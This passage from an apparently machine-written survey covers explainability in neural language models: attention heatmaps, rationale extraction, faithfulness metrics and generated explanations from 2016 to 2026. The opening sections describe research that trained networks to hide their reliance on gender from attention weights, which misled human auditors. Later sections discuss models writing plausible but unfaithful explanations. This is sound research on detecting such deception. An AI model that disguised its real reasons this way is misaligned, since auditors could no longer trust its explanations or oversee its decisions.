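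Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this copying directly in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They labelled biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns, so an accurate network had to use the pronouns. They then trained networks to keep the attention weights on the pronouns very low. When they set these weights to zero, a BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while a network that processed each word separately fell to about 50%.

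They also tested whether such weights could mislead people. Networks predicted whether a biography described a surgeon or another physician, using data in which gender was a strong clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put about half of its attention on gendered words, while the manipulated version put less than 0.1% on them and was just as accurate. Three graduate students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). Removing the gendered words lowered accuracy by only about three points, so this task gives weaker evidence of reliance on gender than the pronoun task does. An auditor who sees only a heatmap cannot rule out manipulation, although the experiments don't show that ordinary heatmaps are misleading.

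### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component trained alongside its other layers. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and chosen new weights freely for each text. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 words, they could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output unchanged. Their result shows that other weights could lead to the same prediction, but not that any working network would produce them.

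They also argued that a heatmap offers an explanation, but not necessarily the only one. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) includes an example in which the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the document says that Crawford married four times, and another describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. Either sentence is enough to support the claim, so neither makes the other a bad explanation. The argument applies less well to "waste" and "was", because "was" gives a reader no reason to call a review negative.

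Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that researchers can run on their own models:

1. Fix all the weights at the same value. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network doesn't need attention, and its weights are a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On two news datasets F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both.
2. Retrain the network from different random starting points and measure how much the weights vary. In eight runs they varied little on the short film reviews of the SST dataset. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.
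3. Give the weights to an MLP that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help it.
4. Train an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions with different weights.

The adversary's loss for each text is:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The subscript $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original network, and $\alpha$ is a set of attention weights. KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the adversary's weights further from the original ones. The adversary must use the same parameters for every text, so it is much more constrained than a separate search for each text.

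The table gives F1 scores for predicting the label.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP | all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP | learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP | taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
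| MLP | taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original weights captured something about the texts that the adversary's weights had lost.

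But that doesn't make the original weights more faithful. The adversary may have moved information into neighbouring vectors, as Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM did. The adversary's weights would then be useless to an MLP that handles each word separately, even if they correctly showed which vectors the adversary relied on. The MLP test therefore shows that attention tends to find informative words, but not whether those words drove a particular decision.

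The adversary was also fairly successful, matching the original's F1 on all four datasets with an average JSD of at least 0.4. On IMDb it reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes a similar distance lowered F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. Their remaining disagreement with Jain and Wallace is largely about what counts as an explanation. If a plausible explanation is enough, alternatives are not a problem, but people then have to judge its quality. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still describes the weights as useful for diagnosing faults, such as a model attending to the wrong part of the data, but urges great caution in drawing conclusions from them.

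### Attention in large language models

The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer, whereas each layer of a Transformer mixes the vectors again. The largest weights can also fall on words that carry no relevant meaning. Language models give a disproportionate share of attention to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, a pattern called the attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports that one small LLaMA model gave over three and a half times as much attention to the token 100 places back as to the token five places back, apparently because the more distant token was often the start of the text.

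Dangal and Shakya also changed the weights while the models were running. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they expected to help models keep track of earlier text. This raised attention to them by 16% to 24% at short range but brought no benefit in GPT-2 or the smallest LLaMA model. It may have harmed a larger LLaMA model, and its effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention describes processing but doesn't control how well a model uses its context. The largest model had only about three billion parameters, and they applied the change to every layer at once, so particular attention heads (the parallel copies within a layer) could still matter a great deal.

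*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to produce a certain word with cases where it produced the word anyway. When the model was most inclined to use the word, "Do not" received a 0.006 share of its attention whether it obeyed or not. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. A heatmap would therefore look almost the same for both outcomes. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

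### Letting the classifier see only the highlighted words

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) had already introduced a model that avoids part of the problem. One network, called the generator, receives the whole text and selects some of its words, but writes no new ones. A second network, the encoder, makes the prediction from the selected words alone.

Let $z_t$ be 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a text $x$ with the correct rating $y$, the cost of a selection $z$ is:

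$$\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)=\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the encoder's squared error when it receives only the selected words. The second penalizes every selected word, and the third penalizes each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.02, selecting the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the middle of a beer review adds 0.06 for length and 0.04 for one start and one stop, or 0.10 in all. Six isolated words would add 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30.

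Lei and colleagues train the model to minimise the expected loss over the selections the generator might make. They sample selections and use REINFORCE, as Hendricks and colleagues did for bird photographs, but with a loss in place of a reward, so selections with a high loss become less likely. The model learns from ratings alone, without human highlights.

They tested it on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed each aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that selected about as many words. The figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate. These scores measure agreement with people. The argument for faithfulness rests on the design, in which the encoder receives only the selected words,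 so no other word can directly affect its prediction.

This guarantee has limits. Glockner and colleagues, whose own model predicts from a single selected sentence, point out that the selection does not show whether the model used all the information in that sentence. The guarantee also covers only the second step. The generator receives the whole text and trains together with the encoder, so it could in principle choose the label itself and signal it through the words it selects. If it selected "frowning" for contradictions and "camera" for neutral pairs, the encoder could learn the code. The highlight would then accurately show what the encoder received, but not the reason for the decision.

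Restricting the input can also reveal shortcuts. In one reading task, annotators marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model was still right 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 67.7% for an unrestricted model. The results varied considerably between runs, but they suggest that the unrestricted model gained little from combining sentences.

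### Measuring how faithful a highlight is

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets with human highlights and proposed two measures of faithfulness. For a model that gives label $\ell$ to input $x$, with highlighted words $r$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{comprehensiveness}&=p(\ell\mid x)-p(\ell\mid x\setminus r)\\ \text{sufficiency}&=p(\ell\mid x)-p(\ell\mid r)\end{aligned}$$

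Here $x\setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the words that mattered should lower the label's probability. Sufficiency should be low, since those words alone should give the label nearly the same probability. In the running example, the network gives contradiction a probability of 0.84. If that fell to 0.30 without "smiling" and "frowning", comprehensiveness would be 0.54. If those two words alone gave 0.80, sufficiency would be 0.04.

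Neither measure uses human highlights. For methods that give each word a score, DeYoung and colleagues computed each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then averaged the results.

| Method | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
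| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On e-SNLI, attention is barely better than random scores for comprehensiveness and worse for sufficiency. On film reviews it clearly beats random scores, so its value depends on the task. LIME has some advantage in this comparison because it also works by deleting words. Deletion is also an imperfect test, because a sentence with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may change for that reason alone. When a text contains two good reasons, as with Joan Crawford's marriages, removing one may change nothing, and a faithful highlight would then get a low comprehensiveness score.

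### Which highlights people prefer

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Explanation Generation for Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared ordinary attention with their own method, which learns a gate for each word that reduces how much of the passage passes through each layer. Annotators rated both methods' highlights for 100 multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly. The highlights were the ten top-scoring words with two neighbours on each side.

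The annotators rated 18% of the attention highlights acceptable or better, compared with 80% of the gated ones. The attention scores were an average over all the heads in the model, and they nearly always highlighted words at the start and end of the passage, next to the special markers. This makes them a weak baseline, although Cui and colleagues also checked all 144 heads and found none that worked consistently.

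The ratings measure plausibility, and the model's design gives reason to doubt that the gated highlights are faithful. The model processes each question once with the full passage to produce the answer and once with the gates to produce the highlight. In a check on 100 questions the model had answered wrongly, 56% of the gated highlights reasonably supported the correct answer, compared with 18% for attention. A highlight that supports an answer the model didn't choose can't explain its choice.

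### What a perfectly faithful highlight leaves out

Even a method that highlights exactly the words that determined a decision wouldn't show how the network combined them. For the children at the camera, suppose it highlights "smiling" and "frowning", and tests confirm that the network used both words and no others. The network might output "contradiction" whenever a premise contains "smiling" and a hypothesis contains "frowning". Another network might do so only when the same people are supposed to be doing both, so a complete highlight would also have to include "children" and "kids". Those four words still wouldn't show that the network had matched the children with the kids or identified who was smiling.

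The two networks can differ on new inputs. Given the premise "A woman is smiling at a child" and the hypothesis "The child is frowning", the first would wrongly predict "contradiction", while the second could correctly predict "neutral". A line drawn between two highlighted words would show that they are linked, but not whether the network treated them as opposites, synonyms or a pair that often occurs with one label.

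A highlight can contain only words from the input, so it also leaves out background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody smiles and frowns at once. One of the better highlights in Cui and colleagues' study has a similar gap. The correct answer is that African American women use the internet more than men, and the highlight reads "60 percent of women are online, compared with 50 percent of men". The reader can easily compare the two numbers, but the highlight gives no evidence that the network did.

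Some decisions depend on missing information. If the hypothesis were "The children's father is taking the picture", the right label would be neutral, because the premise doesn't mention who is holding the camera. A highlighter can mark "father" in the hypothesis, but there is nothing in the premise to mark. Attention weights are particularly unsuited to this case because they must sum to 1, so some words receive weight even when none is evidence.

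Jain and Wallace tested a network that predicted diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicated the disease. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same result. It probably made that prediction because those words were missing, which a heatmap of the remaining words cannot show. A written explanation could say "The notes do not mention diabetes", though researchers would still have to test whether that was the network's reason.

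## Transformer decoders and pretrained language models, 2019 to 2022

The LSTM decoders of 2018 learned to write only from human-written explanations. Starting in 2019, researchers replaced them with Transformers, usually pretrained to predict words in large collections of ordinary text. By 2020, a single model could write both the answer and the explanation, with no separate decoder.

### How a Transformer decoder writes

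An LSTM squeezes everything it has written so far into one memory vector. A Transformer decoder keeps a vector for every earlier word and averages them with attention weights. It derives three vectors from each word's current vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $i$, with $d$ as the length of the keys, one layer computes:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}\quad(j\le i),\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

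This step is called masked self-attention because the sums stop at $i$. During training, the program has the whole human explanation, and the mask keeps words after position $i$ out of the calculation. The program can then train on all positions in parallel, though the finished decoder still writes one word at a time.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, but takes its keys and values from the encoded input. Camburu and colleagues' better LSTM attended to the input in a similar way once for each word it wrote, whereas a Transformer does so in every layer. Models such as GPT-2 have no separate encoder and treat the input and the explanation as one sequence, so they use masked self-attention to attend to both the input and the words already written.

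Pretraining minimizes the usual loss, $-\ln p$ for each word, on general text, and fine-tuning then minimizes the same loss on human explanations. By then the decoder can already form sentences and has learned many facts about the world, so it mainly needs to learn from the explanations what sort of sentence to write.

### A decoder with a memory of phrase relations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, gave a Transformer decoder a third thing to attend to: a list of how phrases in the premise relate to phrases in the hypothesis. A task model produces the list in the course of choosing a label. It splits both sentences into phrases by rules and pairs two phrases if each is the other's closest match. An MLP then estimates whether each pair is an entailment, neutral or a contradiction. For the running example, with invented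 probabilities, the result might be:

| Premise phrase | Hypothesis phrase | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | The kids | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| smiling | are frowning | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| waving | none | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| at a camera | none | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Fixed formulas turn these numbers into scores for the whole sentence pair. If $K$ phrases have partners and $K'$ is the total including those without, then:

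$$S_E=\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K'}p_k(E)\Big]^{1/K'},\qquad S_C=\max_{k\le K}p_k(C),\qquad S_N=\max_{k\le K'}p_k(N)\,(1-S_C)$$

A single pair of contradictory phrases is enough to make the sentences contradictory, while entailment requires every phrase to fit. Here the three scores are 0.44, 0.85 and 0.015, and dividing the contradiction score, 0.85, by their sum gives a probability of 0.65. The model trains only on sentence labels, so annotators don't have to mark which phrases contradict each other.

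The decoder's memory has one row for each matched pair. A row joins the two phrase vectors, of 768 numbers each, to three numbers that encode the predicted relation. An MLP transforms the rows into $\tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_K$, which together form the matrix $\tilde M$. With $y_{i-1}$ as the vector of the previous word, the decoder computes:

$$a=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde M y_{i-1}),\qquad c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\tilde m_k,\qquad g_i=\mathrm{MLP}([c;\,y_{i-1}])+c$$

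The vector $g_i$ then goes through masked self-attention over the words written so far and cross-attention over the encoded sentences. If the decoder has written "Children cannot" and the two rows score 0 and 2, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so $c$ mostly carries the information that "smiling" contradicts "are frowning".

Highlighted words leave out this kind of relation, and Wu and colleagues measured how useful it was. They fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained Transformer with 60 million parameters, to write e-SNLI explanations, and then gave it extra information. SacreBLEU is a standardised version of BLEU that splits text into words differently.

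| Generator | BLEU | SacreBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention, 2018 | 27.58 | not given |
| *NILE* (GPT-2) | 28.57 | 32.51 |
| T5-small | 27.75 | 31.74 |
| T5-small with human highlights and the correct label | 27.91 | 32.20 |
| T5-small with predicted phrase relations | 29.91 | 33.96 |

Human highlights added almost nothing, while the predicted phrase relations added two points, even though the output of the model that predicted them often differed from human annotations. The model's most accurate version chose the right label for 87.6% of pairs. Its phrase relations matched human annotations with an average F1 of 56, compared with 71 between annotators. The decoder could also bypass the memory, because cross-attention gives it both full sentences.

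### LSTM and Transformer generators on the same data

Moving from an LSTM to T5-small, a pretrained Transformer, raised the BLEU score only from 27.58 to 27.75. Human judges reached very different conclusions. For *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system. They used GPT-2 to generate the explanations and replaced the BiLSTM and MLP that had processed them with RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer classifier.

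| | BiLSTM and LSTM, 2018 | GPT-2 and RoBERTa, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI label accuracy | 81.71% | 86.22% |
| SNLI, correct explanations among correct labels | 64.27% | 92.47% |

Both studies graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Camburu and colleagues did the grading themselves and gave partial credit, while Kumar and Talukdar averaged yes-or-no judgements from five non-experts. Kumar and Talukdar's figure fell to 76.62% when an explanation had to satisfy every annotator.

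The improvement in explanations on MultiNLI, whose sentences do not come from photo captions, is too large to be due to the grading. Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model gave sound explanations for only about 2% of its correct labels there. The rebuilt system did so for 47%, although its label accuracy, at 56%, was about the same as before.

Neither comparison separates the effect of the Transformer from that of its pretraining, or the effect of the decoder from that of the rest of the network. PETER, the small recommender trained without a pretrained language model, scored only slightly higher in BLEU than a GRU, which hints that pretraining accounted for most of the improvement.

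### Explaining before answering

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, expected explanations to improve a model's answers. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. Crowd workers who knew the right answer, "have fun", highlighted words in the question and wrote a reason: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The resulting dataset is called CoS-E.

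The CAGE system has two stages. GPT, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, receives the question and the answer choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and continues the text with an explanation. BERT, a pretrained classifier, then receives the question, the explanation and one choice at a time, and scores each choice.

| What BERT receives besides the question | Accuracy, three choices (development set) | Accuracy, five choices (test set) |
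|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Human explanations, in training only | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| CAGE's explanations | 72.6% | 55.7% |

The method gained nearly nine points on the first version of the dataset but lost one point on the harder version. Some of the failures show that the answer can disagree with the explanation even when the explanation is written first. For a question about where to store spare linens, GPT wrote that the only place for them is a dresser drawer, which was the correct answer, but BERT chose another place.

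The explanations themselves were also fairly poor. They had a BLEU score of 4.1 against human explanations. People who read only an explanation picked the same answer as the model 42% of the time. With human explanations, readers picked the annotator's answer only 52% of the time, so the training data also had weaknesses.

Rajani and colleagues also ran a direct comparison of highlights and sentences, using human ones as BERT's input in both training and testing.

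| Human explanation given to BERT | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Written sentence | 84.5% | 89.8% |

The researchers conclude, correctly, that sentences supply far more than a pointer to the important words, but part of what they supply is the answer, which appears in 58% of them. When the model was given the question and only sentences that shared no word with any choice, its accuracy was 67.6%. This is above BERT's 63.8% without help, but slightly below the result for highlights.

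### One explanation for every label

*NILE* generates an explanation for each possible label and uses a classifier to choose among them. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, with about 345 million parameters each, using sentence pairs with a different label for each copy. For the children at the camera, the contradiction model might produce "Children cannot smile and frown at the same time", and the entailment model something false, such as "Frowning is a way of smiling". RoBERTa scores the three explanations together with the sentence pair, and the highest score determines the label.

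In one version, a bad explanation for entailment also counts as evidence for contradiction:

$$s_C=\ln\big(e^{f(t_C)}+e^{g(t_E)}\big)$$

Here $t_C$ and $t_E$ are the contradiction and entailment candidates. The function $f$ measures support for a candidate's claim, and $g$ measures evidence against it. If $f(t_C)$ is 2 and $g(t_E)$ is 1, the score for contradiction is 2.31.

Kumar and Talukdar saw that RoBERTa might ignore the content of the explanations. Because explanations for different labels are phrased differently, it could recognise the entailment candidate by its style and then judge only whether the pair is an entailment. They therefore added training examples that replace the real explanation with a random one of the same type, and trained RoBERTa to give the random one a lower score.

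| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations, first 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt explain-then-predict | 86.2% | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa receives explanations only (best version) | 88.1% | 78.0 |
| *NILE*, with the formula above | 90.9% | 81.4 |
| Label first, matching explanation attached afterwards | 91.5% | 81.4 |

*NILE* is about half a point less accurate than the system in the last row, which picks its label without using an explanation. The two systems score the same on explanation quality because the same three generators produce their explanations. Ratings of the explanations therefore cannot show whether an explanation affected the decision. Researchers can test this in *NILE* by swapping the explanations and checking whether the label changes.

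### Label and explanation from one decoder

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, used a single model instead of separate modules. They started from T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another, and added the word "explain" to the start of the input. For a film review, the model learns to output the label and then the explanation, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain" in the input, the model outputs only the label, so they could also train it on examples that have no explanation.

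The joint loss and its weight $\alpha$ also disappear, so training gives the label no more weight than any other word of the output. This did not visibly reduce label accuracy. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, had the best accuracy on e-SNLI up to that point.

| Dataset | Score for the answers | Explanations judged good, WT5 | Explanations judged good, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3% | 90% | 78% |
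| CoS-E | 82.7% | 30% | 16% |
| Film reviews (quoted passages) | 99.0% | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC, reading questions (quoted passages) | 86.6 (F1) | 50% | 51% |

The low figures for CoS-E are partly due to the poor quality of the dataset's human explanations. For example, the explanation given for why someone fills a printer with ink is "health complications".

Narang and colleagues report a BLEU score of 33.7 for their model on e-SNLI, compared with 27.6 for the 2018 LSTM. Most of this gap is probably due to scoring, because they used SacreBLEU, which gives scores about four points higher than ordinary BLEU for the texts in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The scoring difference may also account for their finding that 100 human explanations were enough to beat the LSTM's score. However, they also found on CoS-E that the generated text was no worse with 100 explanations than with thousands.

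Pretraining made it easier for a model to learn to write an explanation than to quote passages from the input as highlights, which took far more annotated examples. On MultiRC, the match between the model's highlights and human selections dropped to zero with fewer than 10,000 examples.

The model also learned to write explanations for a dataset for which it had seen only labels. After it was trained on explanations from e-SNLI and labels from MultiNLI, raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MultiNLI.

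### Highlights, background facts and a sentence in one system

A pretrained model's general knowledge stays hidden in its parameters. Majumder and colleagues built RExC to bring some of it into the open, in five steps:

1. A Transformer sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each input word and selects a few, such as "men", "people" and "bicycle race". The penalties for long or scattered selections follow Lei and colleagues.
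2. A language model trained on commonsense facts generates statements about the selected words, such as "bicycle race requires bikes".
3. A second set of gates picks the relevant statements.
4. A decoder writes an explanation from those statements and the original input.
5. A final layer predicts the label from the decoder's last vector and the input.

The system samples its gates from a probability distribution that allows ordinary gradients, so it can be trained without REINFORCE. It learns from labels and human-written explanations, without human highlights.

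Majumder and colleagues had people rate explanations from this and earlier systems in the same way, for 250 correct answers per system. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer. A "yes" scored 100, and weaker replies scored 67, 33 or 0.

| System | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI rating | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NILE* | 91.9 | 84.3 | – | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 72.1 | 59.5 |
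| WT5 | 92.1 | 85.3 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| RExC | 92.9 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| RExC without highlights and facts | 92.2 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| Human explanations | – | 98.1 | – | 84.8 |

The highlights and facts clearly improved the explanations but barely changed the labels on e-SNLI. A version that never trained on human explanations, and presented the selected facts as its own, was still rated 88.3 on e-SNLI, higher than WT5. Looking facts up in an existing database worked less well than generating them (87.6 against 94.9), partly because the database returned nothing for 23% of examples.

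Ratings like these are comparable only within one study. Raters here gave a full "yes" to 74.5% of the human CoS-E explanations, whereas Narang and colleagues' raters accepted 16%.

RExC's highlight also carries a weaker guarantee than Lei and colleagues' did, because the final layer receives the whole input and can use words outside the highlight.

### Pretrained decoders for images

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) compared LSTM and GPT-2 decoders on image tasks in *e-ViL*. One of their datasets, e-SNLI-VE, replaces each SNLI premise with the photograph it describes. Because a photograph shows more than its caption, 39% of the "neutral" labels in the test and validation data were wrong, and annotators replaced them.

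Their model, e-UG, combines GPT-2 with UNITER, a pretrained Transformer that processes image regions and words together. RVT, an earlier system, also uses GPT-2 but gives it only the names of objects in the picture. The ratings below use the scale just described, which Majumder and colleagues took from this study.

| Model and text generator | VQA-X answers | VQA-X explanations | e-SNLI-VE answers | e-SNLI-VE explanations |
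|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, LSTM | 76.4 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 59.6 |
| Wu and Mooney, LSTM | 75.5 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| RVT, GPT-2 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 72.0 | 59.4 |
| e-UG, GPT-2 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| NLX-GPT, small GPT-2 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 73.9 | 67.4 |
| Human explanations | – | 84.5 | – | 76.2 |

Judging by RVT's scores, GPT-2 by itself made little difference. The larger gain came when GPT-2 also received UNITER's vectors. Raters found statements untrue to the image in 16% of e-UG's explanations, compared with 20% to 25% for the other three models. For all four of Kayser and colleagues' models, raters said that between 23% and 26% of explanations failed to justify the answer.

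Kayser and colleagues tested a pretrained decoder that received only the question and the answer, without the image. It beat both LSTM systems on both datasets by BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in generated and human sentences, but its CIDEr score on VQA-X was far lower than theirs. BERTScore agreed better with human ratings than the other automatic measures did, but the correlation was only 0.29.

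*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) applied WT5's approach for text to images. A fixed image encoder feeds a reduced version of GPT-2, which writes the answer, "because" and the explanation as a single string. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) contrasts this with Park and colleagues' model, which answers first and explains in a separate step. NLX-GPT takes 55 to 93 milliseconds per example, compared with about 929 for e-UG. Its explanations were rated much higher than e-UG's on VQA-X and slightly lower on e-SNLI-VE, where its accuracy was also more than five points lower. Its lead in answer accuracy on VQA-X is less certain, because Sammani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any annotator had given it.

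### When the separate decoder disappears

In the systems of 2016 to 2018, one module made the prediction and another generated the explanation. A researcher could freeze the prediction module, list exactly which vectors the explanation module received, and replace the explanation module without changing any prediction. In WT5 and NLX-GPT, the same parameters produce both the label and the explanation, so the models can't be divided this way.

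A single model needs only one loss and one format for every task, and it made NLX-GPT much faster. It also lets the explanation draw on more of the computation behind the decision. In WT5, each word of the explanation can attend to vectors the model computed in each layer while producing the label, whereas Camburu and colleagues' decoder had no access to the classifier's layers.

Sammani and colleagues go further and call their model, NLX-GPT, faithful, arguing that its explanation is connected to the reasoning behind the answer. Shared parameters make such a connection possible but do not guarantee it. The model still learns from explanations people wrote for correct answers, and it still produces its answer before the explanation. It can also explain another network's answer if a user adds that answer to the question, which counts against the claim of faithfulness. Because it has no access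 to that network's computation, it must be writing a reason that suits the answer, and it could do the same for its own answers. Narang and colleagues are more careful and warn that their model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

A single model no longer has a fixed decision to explain, because fine-tuning it to produce explanations also changes the network that makes the decision. With WT5, adding the word "explain" also changes the input, so the label the model gives with an explanation could in principle differ from the one it gives without.

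Large language models in 2025 and 2026 usually need no dataset of explanations for a particular task. A user asks for a reason or puts a few worked examples in the prompt, as in the e-SNLI prompt from 2025 described earlier. If the model gives the answer first, it follows the same order as WT5. Reasoning models write out their working before the answer, often at great length, and much of their training rewards correct final answers rather than resemblance to human explanations. The answer can then depend on the working, as in CAGE, but one network writes both. If the user later asks why the model gave that answer, the model generates new text with the answer already part of its input.

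## Do written explanations describe the decision? Tests from 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, researchers have developed tests of whether an explanation is faithful, because readers' ratings and similarity to human sentences cannot show this. In most of these tests, researchers change the input or the explanation and check whether the label and the explanation change together.

### Making a model contradict itself

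Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for inputs that make an e-SNLI model contradict its own explanations. They chose the explain-then-predict model with attention. The search has three steps:

1. A program takes the model's explanation for a test pair and turns it into contradictory statements. It removes a "not", or moves the content into a phrase typical of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
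2. A network trained to run the task backwards receives the premise and a contradictory statement, and writes a hypothesis that might lead the model to that statement.
3. The original model explains the new pair. The search succeeds if the explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. For example, one premise describes a guy snowboarding in midair. The model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" for the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", but "Snowboarding is not done outside" for "The guy is outside".

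The true number is probably higher, because the program missed any contradiction phrased in different words. But Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they searched by hand in three experiments, so ordinary use would seldom expose them.

A contradiction between two explanations shows that something went wrong, but not where. Suppose a model explains one answer about a photograph with "there is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same photograph with "there is no dog in the image". It may have detected the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in the model's image recognition.

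### Whether explaining first makes an explanation faithful

In the snowboarding example, the second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. It predicted "contradiction" from the false sentence. Researchers often call such designs faithful by construction.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the explanation. A model that writes its explanation before predicting meets this added requirement, but the explanation may still misdescribe how the model reached its prediction.

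In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar argue that this is likely. The first network learns to explain the correct label, so it has to work out the label before it can write a suitable explanation. The second network can then recover the label from the explanation's phrasing alone. In the example of the children at the camera, the first network might react only to "frowning", and the second only to "cannot" and "at the same time". The label would then depend on the explanation, even though the smile affected neither network.

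Their own system writes one explanation for each label and then scores them, so they could test what the scorer uses. They removed parts of the scorer's input and measured label accuracy on the development set. In another test, they replaced each explanation with one of the same type written for a different sentence pair.

| Version of the scorer | Full input | Explanations removed | Sentence pair removed | Explanations from other pairs |
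|---|---|---|---|---|
| All explanations in one text | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Each explanation scored separately | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Scored separately, trained to reject mismatched explanations | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

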